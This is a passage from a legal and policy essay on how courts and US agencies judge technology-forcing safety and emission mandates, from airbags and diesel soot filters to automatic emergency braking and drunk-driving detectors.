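He dealt with the risk to children in a few lines. He accepted that a rapidly inflating airbag might injure passengers who were out of position, especially children, but argued that newer gas generators could inflate the bag more slowly at first, to move the person gently away from the dashboard. He cited no test showing that this worked. In a footnote, he mentioned the infant who had died and doubted that any restraint could have saved the child. According to the Department of Transportation, a six-week-old baby died after emergency braking threw it into the dashboard before the crash. If this is the same case, it is poor evidence about whether an inflating airbag harms children.

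The Department had also found no significant airbag injuries to badly positioned people in road use, but there had been only 89 deployments, and few of those can have involved a child sitting close to the dashboard. Eaton had told regulators years earlier that it expected to solve this problem soon. The court accepted another promising design as an answer, and airbags later killed children. This is the weakest part of the decision, because the risk was already known and the court could have asked NHTSA for tests aimed at it.

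### The duty to monitor

In return for accepting tests as evidence, Wright required NHTSA to "monitor closely the road experience" with any standard based on experiments and to make the changes that this experience shows to be necessary. He did not specify which data the agency should collect, how often it should review them, or how bad the results would have to be before it changed the rule.

He noted that the Department intended to run an "intensive monitoring program", but in the words he quoted, its purpose was to "oversee the implementation plans". An NHTSA official also told the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the agency would monitor prices and manufacturers' progress towards compliance. This kind of monitoring can show that a factory is running late, but finding out whether an airbag has hurt a child requires investigating crashes after the cars are on the road.

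The phased timetable in Adams's rule would have put airbags in large cars first, and the court thought this experience would be useful when manufacturers later fitted them in small cars. NHTSA rescinded the rule in 1981, before the first compliance date.

### Removing a mandate for lack of evidence

NHTSA rescinded the rule because manufacturers planned to meet it mainly with automatic belts that owners could detach. Compliance would cost about $1 billion, and the agency said it could not reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point rise in belt use. A federal appeals court found that belt use would have to rise by 13 points to justify the cost, and that there was no evidence the rule would fail to achieve this. The court held that it could uphold the agency's decision only on the basis of a "well justified refusal to seek more evidence."

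The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *State Farm* (1983) that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily, but it did not go as far as the appeals court, because it accepted that an agency with well-supported doubts could repeal a standard without direct evidence. The lack of reliable road data did not settle the question, so NHTSA had to reason from what it knew. The Court pointed out that an automatic belt, once reattached, stays in use until somebody detaches it again, so it would protect forgetful people who fail to buckle an ordinary belt. Since 20% to 50% of motorists already wore belts sometimes, there were grounds to expect a substantial increase in belt use, although the Court left that judgement to NHTSA.

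Some of the field data also seemed to favour the rule. NHTSA had discounted high belt use in cars with automatic belts partly because most of those cars had an interlock. But in 1980 GM sold 13,000 Chevettes with automatic belts but no interlock, and NHTSA's own figures put belt use in that model at 70% with automatic belts and 31% with manual ones. These figures do not answer the agency's other objection, that the buyers were not typical.

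The Court unanimously faulted NHTSA for giving no reason not to require airbags, since the agency's objection concerned detachable belts. The justices split five to four on the belts. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four in the minority, thought that NHTSA had adequately explained why it expected only a small increase in belt use. He noted that the agency's change of view seemed to be related to the election of a president from another party.

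The Court required NHTSA to explain the repeal because it presumed that an existing rule reflects the agency's informed judgement about how to carry out the law. It suggested that NHTSA could have suspended or delayed the rule while it studied an airbag requirement. The presumption also protects mistaken rules, although reports of actual harm would give an agency a much better explanation for repeal than uncertainty would.

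Under the later *Prometheus* decision, agencies generally don't have to commission their own studies. This makes it easier to issue a mandate using existing tests, and should also make it easier to repeal one using existing data.

### Airbags and truck brakes together

Wright upheld the airbag rule less than a year after Ely's truck brake decision, which he distinguished in a footnote. He wrote that NHTSA had lost the earlier case partly because it failed to respond to bad results from the road. His explanation supports the narrower reading of Ely's decision, under which good tests are enough until credible reports of danger come in.

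The facts fit that explanation fairly well. NHTSA had investigated the deaths in airbag cars, and it believed it understood the three accidental inflations on the road and could prevent more. It had no comparable answers about antilock truck brakes. It also had far more test evidence for airbags than for the brakes, so a regulator with little test evidence can't safely rely on the airbag decision.

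An airbag that does not inflate usually leaves people no worse off than if they had no airbag, unlike a failed antilock system on one of the 1970s trucks. The exception is people who stopped wearing a belt because they trusted the airbag, but NHTSA argued that airbags would reduce deaths and injuries overall even if nobody wore lap belts any more.

The decisions are harder to reconcile if Ely meant his stricter wording about the possibility of greater danger. Airbags could not have passed that test, since everyone knew they might injure some people. His "reasonable probability" wording allows weighing the harm a device does against the harm it prevents. The Supreme Court has not chosen between the decisions, but in *State Farm* it cited the Sixth Circuit's and agreed that safety standards could be "technology-forcing", meaning they can require something better than industry can yet make.

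Neither the airbag decision nor the truck brake decision dealt with harms too rare to show up in a small fleet. NHTSA could answer every report of a problem and still miss the danger to children, because a fleet of 12,000 cars might not produce any reports of it.

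## How technology-forcing laws judge devices that are not ready

When NHTSA required airbags, it could crash-test cars that had them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has often had less evidence. Under the Clean Air Act, it has set pollution limits that manufacturers could meet only with equipment that nobody had yet made durable enough to sell.

Nobody can collect field evidence on equipment that isn't ready, so EPA forecasts that it will be ready by the deadline. Judges can check the data and assumptions behind the forecast, though they can't know whether it will come true. The leading decisions come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that also upheld the airbag rule.

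These forecasts are mostly about whether industry can comply in time. The safety of the finished device gets less attention than it does in vehicle safety cases, partly because a pollution filter that stops working usually leaves the air no dirtier than it would be without one.

### The costs of two possible mistakes

In 1970 Congress ordered car makers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by at least 90% between the 1970 and 1975 models. Congress knew the technology might not be ready, so it let manufacturers apply for a one-year suspension. To get one, they had to show, among other things, that they had tried in good faith and that effective technology was not available. EPA turned down all the applications in May 1972. International Harvester, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler challenged the refusal in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Circuit, 1973).

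EPA had results from 500 test vehicles. Only one had met both limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to stay within them. But EPA thought the raw results were misleading. For example, some companies had cut a third pollutant, nitrogen oxides, by more than the 1975 rules required, which increased the other two. EPA adjusted the figures for this and several other differences, then predicted each car's emissions with a simple formula:

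emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

EPA used an average deterioration factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, which meant it expected the cars to get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the technology, used 2.5. A Ford emitting 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would end up at 0.24 grams with EPA's factor and 0.75 with the Academy's. The limit was 0.41, so the choice of factor could decide whether the car passed. EPA never explained why it expected no deterioration.

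EPA's prediction for General Motors was even less direct. None of GM's test cars had the catalytic converter that EPA considered most effective, so EPA took GM cars with no converter and calculated how they would perform with one that other companies, mainly Ford, had tested.

Judge Leventhal did not insist on finished technology. Manufacturers needed about two years to tool up for a new model, and their own engineers admitted they could keep improving the design during that time. But he distinguished "prediction" from "prophecy", and required EPA to show that the calculation it was using to overcome unfavourable test results was reliable.

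How much EPA had to show depended on the consequences of a wrong decision. If EPA suspended the limits and the technology turned out to be ready, there would be a year of avoidable pollution. If EPA refused and the technology wasn't ready, the agency would in theory have to stop the big car makers from selling their 1975 models. Leventhal thought this would never happen, since about one in seven American jobs depended on making cars. He expected EPA to relax the limits instead. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that refusal was the safer choice because EPA could relax the limits later but probably couldn't take back a suspension.

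Leventhal thought that relaxing the limits late would hurt Ford, which seemed to be ahead of GM in meeting them. By 1974 Ford might have tooled up to build cleaner cars, which at the time used more fuel, accelerated more slowly and sometimes stalled. If EPA then weakened the limits because GM couldn't meet them, GM could sell cars that drove better, and Ford would be worse off for having prepared to comply.

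The Academy estimated that a one-year suspension would have only a small effect on total emissions. The rules for 1974 models already required cars to emit 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than cars without controls. The stricter limits could even increase emissions if drivers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones. The court therefore concluded that wrongly refusing the suspension would do more harm than wrongly granting it, and it sent the case back to EPA.

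The same comparison won't always favour delay. Waiting a year did little harm here because earlier limits had already achieved most of the benefit. The Department of Transportation expected passive restraints to prevent about 9,000 deaths a year, so the harm from delaying airbags would have weighed much more heavily.

EPA granted the suspension in April 1973 and set weaker interim limits. Further postponements followed, and the full 90% cut in hydrocarbons first applied to 1980 models. The later postponements don't prove that the manufacturers were right about 1975, because fuel economy had become a bigger political concern after the 1973 oil crisis.

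### What a forecast must contain: the diesel trap-oxidizer

In 1980 EPA limited the soot from diesel cars, which emitted 30 to 70 times as much as gasoline cars. The limit was 0.60 grams per mile for 1982 models and 0.20 grams for 1985 models. Manufacturers accepted the 1982 limit. EPA expected them to meet the 1985 limit mainly with the trap-oxidizer, a filter that catches soot and periodically burns it off so that it doesn't clog.

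No trap-oxidizer had come close to lasting the required 50,000 miles. The best result reported to EPA was 12,800 miles on an Opel, in a test with no hills, no hard acceleration and no speeds above 45 mph. The trap caught about 55% of the soot.

The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U. S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981) nevertheless upheld the limit. Judge Mikva wrote that EPA had to answer any theoretical objections to the device, identify the major steps needed to refine it, and give plausible reasons for believing that each could be completed in the time available. The agency did not have to solve every engineering problem itself or rebut speculation that some unspecified factor might get in the way.

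There was no serious theoretical objection. Experiments had shown that burning off the soot could keep a filter working for more than 10,000 miles. GM and EPA agreed that engineers still had to find a durable and efficient filter material, choose a way of burning the soot, and develop a control that would start the burning automatically.

The main dispute was about durability. EPA pointed out that researchers had made rapid progress in the previous 18 months and had tested many materials, including combinations of existing ones. Researchers had run few long tests because they were reluctant to pay for them before solving more basic problems. GM itself had written of a "possibility of 1985 model year production". Mikva accepted these as plausible reasons.

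He was also willing to overlook a test in which EPA's researchers burned a hole through their trap. GM had successfully burned off soot by reducing the engine's air supply, at least at speeds above 35 mph, so one failure did not show that engineers couldn't learn to control the process.

GM's broadest argument was that EPA could not rely on a trap-oxidizer for any model year, because nobody could say without more experiments when one would be ready. Judge Mikva replied that if courts demanded the certainty appropriate to current technology, EPA could not set a limit until the technology to meet it existed, even though Congress had told the agency to press for improvements.

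The "plausible reasons" standard is easy to meet. GM had written only of a possibility, so a forecast based on its statement could meet the standard and still be likely to fail. Using companies' own estimates against them also gives them a reason to sound pessimistic. But without those estimates, EPA would have had to predict the progress of laboratories that it knew less about than the manufacturers did.

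The court noticed that some failures would matter less than others. If the finished filter caught only 55% of the soot, most diesels would still comply, and EPA could bring the rest into compliance by relaxing the limit slightly. But if the filter wore out too soon, EPA would have to change the limit radically for all but the smallest diesels. A regulator can act on a less certain forecast if falling slightly short of it would still leave most of the benefit.

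### Why lead time lowers the proof needed

On its face, the evidence EPA relied on when it won in court in 1981 was no stronger than the evidence it had when it lost in 1973. The biggest difference was that manufacturers had more time left to comply in 1981.

| | 1975 limits for car exhaust | 1985 limit for diesel soot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EPA's decision | May 1972 | Early 1980 |
| Time before production | About two years | Four to five years |
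| Best test evidence | One car within the limits, none driven 50,000 miles | A trap that lasted 12,800 of 50,000 miles |
| Outcome in court | Sent back to EPA | Upheld |

Mikva wrote that a longer lead time makes a forecast less certain, but gives engineers longer to turn a sound idea into a working product and lets the agency change the standard before manufacturers have to commit to mass production. EPA had allowed two to two and a half years for finishing the design and the same again for preparing production, so it could check around the middle of 1982 whether anyone had built a durable filter. If nobody had, it could relax the limit before any company had spent money on tooling, which would avoid the harm that Leventhal feared for Ford.

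The two cases also involved different kinds of evidence. In 1972 EPA was reinterpreting existing data that mostly showed cars failing, and a court can check such work closely. The D.C. Circuit noted that when an agency claims a standard is achievable because somebody has already achieved it, the agency must show that its tests were valid and representative. The court gave agencies more leeway when predicting an invention, because the data did not exist yet.

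EPA had thought 1984 was the more likely date for the trap-oxidizer and had added a year as a margin for error. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called the extra year unnecessary. The margin proved too short, and EPA later postponed the 0.20 gram limit to 1987 models.

Mercedes-Benz sold diesel cars with trap-oxidizers in California from the 1985 model year, so the device technically arrived on time. But the traps clogged, and Mercedes abandoned them within a few years. GM, whose large diesels had been among the dirtiest, stopped selling diesel cars in the United States. Particulate filters became a lasting success in passenger cars only after Peugeot introduced one in Europe in 2000. EPA correctly judged the idea sound but badly underestimated how long the remaining engineering would take.

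The outcome partly supports the court's reasoning, because EPA could correct its mistake by moving the date. It also suggests that "a matter of engineering" is a poor reason for confidence when the unsolved problem is durability, which is hard to test quickly. Truck antilock brakes had also lacked durability.

### What "adequately demonstrated" means

Section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which covers new factories and power plants, leaves EPA less room to rely on forecasts. A limit must reflect the best system of emission reduction that, considering cost and other effects, "the Administrator determines has been adequately demonstrated". The limit generally applies to any plant whose construction begins after EPA proposes it, so EPA can't count on years of research before the limit applies.

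In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement manufacturers argued that a limit was not adequately demonstrated unless an existing plant could meet it. Judge Leventhal disagreed, writing that limits under section 111 could be based on "what may fairly be projected for the regulated future", so EPA could extrapolate from tests. But outsiders had to be able to check those tests, and he sent the limit back because EPA had not released the details in time for manufacturers to comment and had not properly answered their criticisms.

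Another decision that year, *Essex Chemical Corp. v. Ruckelshaus*, described the limits of this approach. The system must be reasonably reliable and efficient, and not exorbitantly costly. Plants need not already achieve the required level routinely, but it can't be purely theoretical or experimental.

In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA limits that required some coal-fired power plants to remove 90% of their sulphur dioxide. Power companies had objected that existing scrubbers had not been shown to do this consistently. The court held that EPA could assume better design and operation, as long as substantial evidence showed that the improvements were feasible and would raise performance enough to meet the limits.

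Section 111 lets EPA set a standard beyond what operating plants have achieved if it can identify specific improvements and show why they should work. The trap-oxidizer of 1980 would probably have failed this test. EPA admitted that no design had yet shown the required efficiency over the required distance, whereas power companies were already using scrubbers at full scale.

### Carbon capture after *Loper Bright*

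Carbon capture takes carbon dioxide out of a power plant's exhaust, usually with a liquid solvent, so that it can be stored underground. In May 2024 EPA set limits for coal plants that planned to keep running after 2038, equivalent to capturing 90% of their carbon dioxide. Those plants had until 2032 to comply. New gas plants that run much of the time faced a similar requirement.

EPA relied heavily on Boundary Dam, a coal unit in Saskatchewan that began capturing carbon in 2014. Its designers had aimed to capture 90%, but breakdowns and maintenance kept its long-term average well below that. Petra Nova, a project in Texas, captured about 90% of the carbon dioxide in the exhaust it treated, but treated only about a third of the exhaust from one coal unit.

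EPA argued, much as it had about scrubbers, that engineers understood what had gone wrong at Boundary Dam and that later plants could avoid those faults. The states and companies that sued replied that 90% capture had not been adequately demonstrated, because no power plant had sustained it on its whole exhaust for a year. This objection is stronger than the one in *Costle*, because there were so few full-scale plants to extrapolate from. But existing plants had more than seven years to comply.

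Under a 2005 energy law, EPA can't treat a technology as adequately demonstrated solely because a plant that received money under that law has used it. This protects industry from a rule based on a subsidized plant that nobody could afford to copy, but it also means that subsidized demonstrations, the easiest way to get field evidence, can't support a mandate on their own.

The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* seven weeks after EPA published the carbon rule. The decision ended the deference courts had given agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes since *Chevron* in 1984.

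*Loper Bright*'s effect on technology-forcing rules depends on which part of the agency's reasoning is in dispute. Judges decide for themselves what a statute means, including whether "has been adequately demonstrated" allows EPA to count improvements that no plant has yet made. They review questions of fact, such as whether a particular solvent will last, under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, which *Loper Bright* did not change.

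*Portland Cement* and *Costle* are older than *Chevron*, so they don't depend on it, although the Supreme Court could still disagree with them. The statute also leaves the finding to what "the Administrator determines", which looks like discretion that courts still respect. The wording for vehicle emissions is even less open to challenge, because those standards take effect after the time EPA finds "necessary to permit the development and application of the requisite technology", as the D.C. Circuit quoted it. Congress would not have allowed time for development if the technology had to exist already.

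No court has settled how this applies to carbon capture. The D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court refused to block the 2024 rule while the case was pending, though Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the challengers were likely to win on at least some points. The D.C. Circuit put the case on hold after the change of administration. In June 2025 EPA proposed repealing the limits, arguing among other things that 90% capture had not been adequately demonstrated. It based this mostly on the same few plants it had used to reach the opposite conclusion just over a year earlier.

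### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. According to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, 20 car makers promised in 2016 to fit it to nearly all their American vehicles by 2022. By the end of 2023, each had it on at least 95%.

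In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to set minimum performance standards for automatic emergency braking. The agency published *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* on 9 May 2024. The rule is technology-forcing because of the level of performance it requires. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also engage at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply.

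NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives, prevent at least 24,000 injuries, and cost $354 million a year. In the agency's announcement, Deputy Administrator Sophie Shulman called the technology "now mature enough to require" and said she expected many vehicles to comply early.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represests most large car makers, asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. In November 2024 the agency clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test, and rejected the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The Alliance challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

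The Alliance has argued that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology. That can't be enough on its own, because courts since *Chrysler* have allowed vehicle standards that go beyond available technology. A stronger argument would be that manufacturers can't develop the technology by the deadline, or that cars meeting the standard would be dangerous in some other way.

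In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing to give manufacturers two more years, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to 1 September 2031 and the small manufacturers' deadline from 2030 to 2032.

NHTSA has only proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking requirements. The existing deadlines remain in force unless the agency issues a final rule changing them, according to Jacob's *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*. Some headlines suggest the delay is already final, including NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* and FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*.

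NHTSA based the proposal partly on preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which the systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). In the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency described "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" on time. It worried that manufacturers would be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not legally sell them.

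These test results are weaker evidence for delay than they may seem, because a technology-forcing standard for 2029 is meant to demand more than many 2025 cars can do. How fast the systems are improving and which problems remain matter more. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", but supporting that claim requires comparing the 2025 results with what the agency expected in 2024. Under *State Farm*, NHTSA would have to explain a change to an existing rule, and uncertainty alone might not be a good enough explanation.

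The proposal's timing is easier to defend, because it came almost three years before the deadline. NHTSA noted that companies make engineering decisions years before a car goes on sale, so if the date has to move, moving it early wastes less money. Companies that have already paid to meet the 2029 date would still lose part of their lead over slower rivals, as Ford might have in the 1970s. They might lose less than Ford, because better brakes may attract buyers, while stalling put most buyers off.

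Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the extension "an unnecessary delay". Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group's complaint that the Department of Transportation is speeding up the deployment of self-driving vehicles, which also use automatic braking. It is fair to ask why the Department is more cautious about automatic braking in ordinary cars than in self-driving vehicles, although the comparison is imperfect because many self-driving vehicles have far more expensive sensors.

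The brakes may also come on when nothing is there. John Bozzella, who leads the Alliance, has said that without substantial changes the standard will make cars behave erratically. Land Line reports that NHTSA began investigating some Freightliner trucks in 2023 after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, and that some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. The 2024 rule doesn't cover heavy trucks, and it includes tests meant to limit false braking. But truckers have blamed false activations on ordinary things such as the shadow of an overpass, and no short series of track tests can include all of those. Two more years would reduce this risk only if manufacturers use them to put improved systems on the road before the deadline.

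## The case for conditional mandates: laws that set the test in advance

When NHTSA proposed delaying its emergency braking standard, nobody had settled beforehand what test results would justify a delay. A conditional mandate is meant to settle such questions in advance by specifying what somebody must show, and by when, for the requirement to start or stay in force.

The early commitment matters because few companies will pay to finish a safety device that nobody has to buy. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) made this argument about devices that detect drunk drivers, telling NHTSA that a requirement "would ensure the necessary additional development effort". The written test addresses Ely's worry about truck brakes, because a device that makes the roads more dangerous should fail it. It also protects manufacturers from a regulator who keeps asking for more proof. Since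 the test is set before the results are known, nobody can pick a standard of proof to suit the data. For the same reason, medical researchers register the outcome they will measure before starting a trial.

A conditional mandate depends on manufacturers believing that it will take effect if the device works, and on the public believing that it will lapse if the device doesn't. Coleman's demonstration plan offered car makers contracts for a fleet but did not provide for a mandate afterward. Three American laws show how differently legislators have written the conditions.

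| | Electronic train brakes | Drunk-driving detectors | Handgun microstamping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 7311 of the FAST Act, 2015 | Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Act, 2021 | California law of 2007 |
| Who decides | US Secretary of Transportation | US Secretary of Transportation | California Department of Justice |
| What they must find | Benefits exceed costs | A standard can satisfy the vehicle safety statute | More than one maker can use the technology, free of patents |
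| Deadline | December 2017 | November 2024, or up to three years later | None |
| If they don't find it | The Secretary must repeal the requirement | The Secretary reports to Congress every year | The requirement never starts |

### Train brakes

An ordinary freight train brakes using a pipe of compressed air that runs the length of the train. To brake, the driver lowers the pressure at the front, but the drop takes several seconds to reach the last car, so the rear of the train pushes into cars that are already slowing. Electronically controlled pneumatic brakes use an electronic signal instead, so every car brakes at almost the same moment.

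The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which writes US rules for dangerous cargo, thought the brakes would reduce the energy of a derailment, so that fewer tank cars would leave the track. In May 2015 it required them on trains with 70 or more loaded tank cars of flammable liquid that travelled faster than 30 mph. Trains carrying the most dangerous liquids had until January 2021 to comply, and the rest had until May 2023. PHMSA estimated that the rule would cost about $490 million over 20 years and bring benefits of $470 million to $1.1 billion, so the benefits could fall slightly short of the cost.

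Seven months later Congress passed the FAST Act. Section 7311 kept the requirement but attached a test to it. The National Academy of Sciences had to compare the electronic brakes with alternatives, such as extra locomotives placed along the train, or a device on the last car that starts the braking from the rear. The Department of Transportation then had to redo its cost-benefit analysis, take public comments, and decide by 4 December 2017 whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Unless the Secretary published a finding that they did, the department had to repeal the requirement.

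The Academy turned the job down in March 2016. According to PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2017), the Academy expected the tests to cost more than $100 million, over a fifth of the estimated cost of the brakes, and doubted it could meet the deadline. The Department ran the tests itself and paid the Academy to review them.

In September 2017 the Academy's committee reported that it could not say conclusively how the electronic brakes compared with other systems in an emergency, but it did not find that they made no difference. The comparison relied heavily on computer models of derailments, and the committee was not satisfied that the Department had shown the models to be accurate.

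The Department still had to decide, and it found that the brakes failed the test in all three of its forecasts of oil traffic. After discounting, the benefits were between 34% and 53% of the costs. Less than two-fifths of those benefits came from avoided damage, and the rest came from railroads' savings on fuel, wheels, inspections and similar expenses.

In the Department's figures, the requirement lost the most money when oil traffic was highest, because equipping each extra train cost more than it saved. The result is therefore not explained by the fall in oil traffic since 2015, or by the Department's traffic forecasts, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned might be too high. The brakes would have broken even only if the avoided damage had been three to six times larger. That figure depends partly on how well the brakes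 work in an emergency, which the committee couldn't determine.

That September, PHMSA (2018) repealed the requirement. It called the repeal "non-discretionary" and did not ask for comments on it, although the public had been able to comment on the analysis a year earlier. In December the Associated Press reported that the analysis had left out up to $117 million of avoidable damage from the most common kind of derailment, in which burning fuel destroys property but doesn't cause mass casualties. The Department admitted the mistake, which it called unintentional, but kept the repeal.

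The omitted $117 million was larger than the Department's highest discounted estimate of all avoided damage, $109 million, though the two figures may use different discounting. The omission probably did not change the outcome, because even with the full amount added, the scenario closest to breaking even would still fall about $47 million short.

Section 7311 therefore produced a decision on time without settling how well the brakes worked. Any doubt about their performance counted against them, because the law required repeal unless somebody showed that the mandate was justified. The timing of the condition also defeated the purpose of committing early, because from December 2015 a railroad that bought the brakes ahead of the deadline risked paying for equipment its competitors might never need.

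The railroads had a little experience with the brakes, because regulators had allowed pilot trains and, in 2008, had relaxed some inspection rules for trains that used them. PHMSA records that GAO recommended collecting data from these operations, and making freight railroads supply it if a new requirement was introduced. A law that made them supply it from the start would have given the Department better evidence than models.

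### Drunk-driving detectors

The 2021 law on drunk-driving technology required the Secretary of Transportation to issue a standard by 15 November 2024. The device must be passive, meaning it works without the driver doing anything. It must accurately detect either impaired driving or a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more, and prevent or limit driving if it does.

If the Secretary determines that such a standard can't meet the general requirements of the vehicle safety statute, the deadline can move by up to three years, to November 2027. Until a standard exists, the Secretary must explain the delay to Congress every year. According to NHTSA's *Bipartisan Infrastructure Law*, after ten years the agency's report must identify the barriers and recommend changes to the law.

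If NHTSA misses the deadline, it therefore has to do little more than write a report. Roll Call's *Infrastructure law has a mandate for tech to stop drunk drivers* (2021) quoted transport analyst Marc Scribner, who predicted within weeks of the law's passage that a report was the most likely result. NHTSA sent one on 13 December 2024, four weeks after the deadline. It sent the next in February 2026, although the law requires one at least every year. Each report is supposed to include an anticipated timeline for the standard, but neither gives a date.

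Whether the technology exists depends on which devices count. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2024) told NHTSA that technology to stop impaired driving was "available now". The car makers' alliance, Auto Innovators (2024), said in the same consultation that sensors fast and accurate enough to decide who may drive "do not currently exist". Courts already order some convicted drivers to blow into a device before their car will start, and NHTSA considers those devices effective. But they don't satisfy the 2021 law, which requires a passive system, because the driver has to blow into them. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) reports that a review of 331 technologies found no product on the market that could identify alcohol impairment in someone who was driving.

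NHTSA has been developing breath and touch sensors with car makers since 2008. In 2024 it expected the breath sensor to be ready for licensing by the end of 2025, and building it into cars to take another 18 to 24 months. According to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), the sensors still weren't ready. Several states are running test vehicles with a version of the breath sensor that the driver has to breathe towards, and the data should help engineers make it passive.

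The car makers' alliance also told NHTSA that standards must be based on available technology. Peck refused to read that condition into the vehicle safety statute in 1972, and the insurers' institute pointed out that NHTSA claims authority to require devices that aren't finished. The lack of a working sensor does not by itself legally bar a standard, but the extension clause lets NHTSA treat it almost as if it did.

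The lack of a test is a bigger legal problem. NHTSA has built a prototype machine that imitates a drunk person's breath. To turn it into a compliance test, NHTSA needs to study how a car's layout and conditions affect the sensor, but no production car has the sensor. Manufacturers, meanwhile, have no official test to design for. A court that followed Peck's ruling on crash dummies would probably want NHTSA to finish the machine before enforcing a standard.

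If NHTSA still hasn't issued a rule by November 2027, a court could order it to act, as courts sometimes do when an agency misses a statutory deadline. But a court can't order the agency to issue a standard that violates the vehicle safety statute, so a lawsuit might only lead to another timetable. The mandate remains in place for now, and The Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired* reports that the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to block its funding in January 2026.

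### What a 99.9% accurate detector would do

NHTSA's main worry about accuracy is the number of driving trips Americans make, an estimated 227 billion a year. In its 2026 report, NHTSA warned that even a detector that was right 99.9% of the time could make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes annually, including both stopping sober drivers and letting drunk ones drive.

Those numbers don't fit together. If the detector makes one decision per trip and is wrong 0.1% of the time, the calculation is:

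227 billion × 0.001 = 227 million mistakes a year

The agency's range fits much better detectors.

| Accuracy | Mistakes in 227 billion trips |
| --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 227 million |
| 99.99% | 22.7 million |
| 99.999% | 2.27 million |

NHTSA does not show its calculation, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. It may have misplaced the decimal point or reused an older example without the time period. Mondaq's *NHTSA proposes standard to curb impaired driving* quotes Ann Carlson, then NHTSA's acting head, as saying that there were nearly 1 billion trips a day and that 99.9% accuracy could mean "a million false positives". That is a million a day, or about 365 million a year.

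NHTSA may also have assumed that only some trips carry a risk of error. It describes the problem as one of accuracy "around the legal limit", and a sensor is much more likely to misjudge somebody who has had two drinks than somebody who has had none. At a 0.1% error rate, tens of millions of mistakes would imply tens of billions of trips at risk. Counting only those trips is reasonable, but NHTSA doesn't mention this assumption in its report.

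Missed drunk drivers can't explain the gap. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, so a detector that missed 0.1% of them would miss only 127,000. Nearly all the mistakes would involve sober drivers. Carscoops' *Federally Mandated Driver Surveillance Tech Faces Delay After New Findings* put the number of stranded sober drivers in the "thousands", which is far too low under any of these interpretations.

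By NHTSA's figures, a detector with a 0.1% error rate would stop about 127 million drunk trips and 227 million sober ones, so nearly two out of three stops would be mistakes. Because drunk trips are a small share of all trips, even a small error rate among sober drivers can produce more wrong stops than right ones. With a 0.001% error rate, only about one stop in 57 would be a mistake. The true share of mistakes is probably lower than these figures suggest, because people underreport their own drunk driving and a second test a few seconds later would clear some sober drivers.

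At 99.9% accuracy, the average American driver could expect to be wrongly prevented from driving about once a year. Owners disabled the seat belt interlocks of 1974 over smaller inconveniences, so NHTSA has good reason to worry about public acceptance. But it has not decided what error rate it would accept, and the 2021 law doesn't specify one, so a company could spend years improving a sensor without knowing whether it was accurate enough.

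NHTSA could fix part of this without waiting for better sensors by publishing a provisional error rate and explaining what would lead it to revise that rate. It has also asked for views on a first stage that would detect drivers with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.15 or above, whom a sensor is less likely to confuse with sober drivers. Nearly two-thirds of deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes involve levels that high, so the first stage could deliver much of the benefit while engineers worked on detecting lower levels.

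### Handgun microstamping

Microstamping is a way of tracing a gun from a spent cartridge. The maker engraves a tiny code on a part such as the firing pin, which stamps the code onto the cartridge case when the gun fires. In 2007 California passed a law requiring microstamping on new models of semiautomatic pistol from 2010, but only once the state's Department of Justice had certified that more than one manufacturer could use the technology without patent restrictions.

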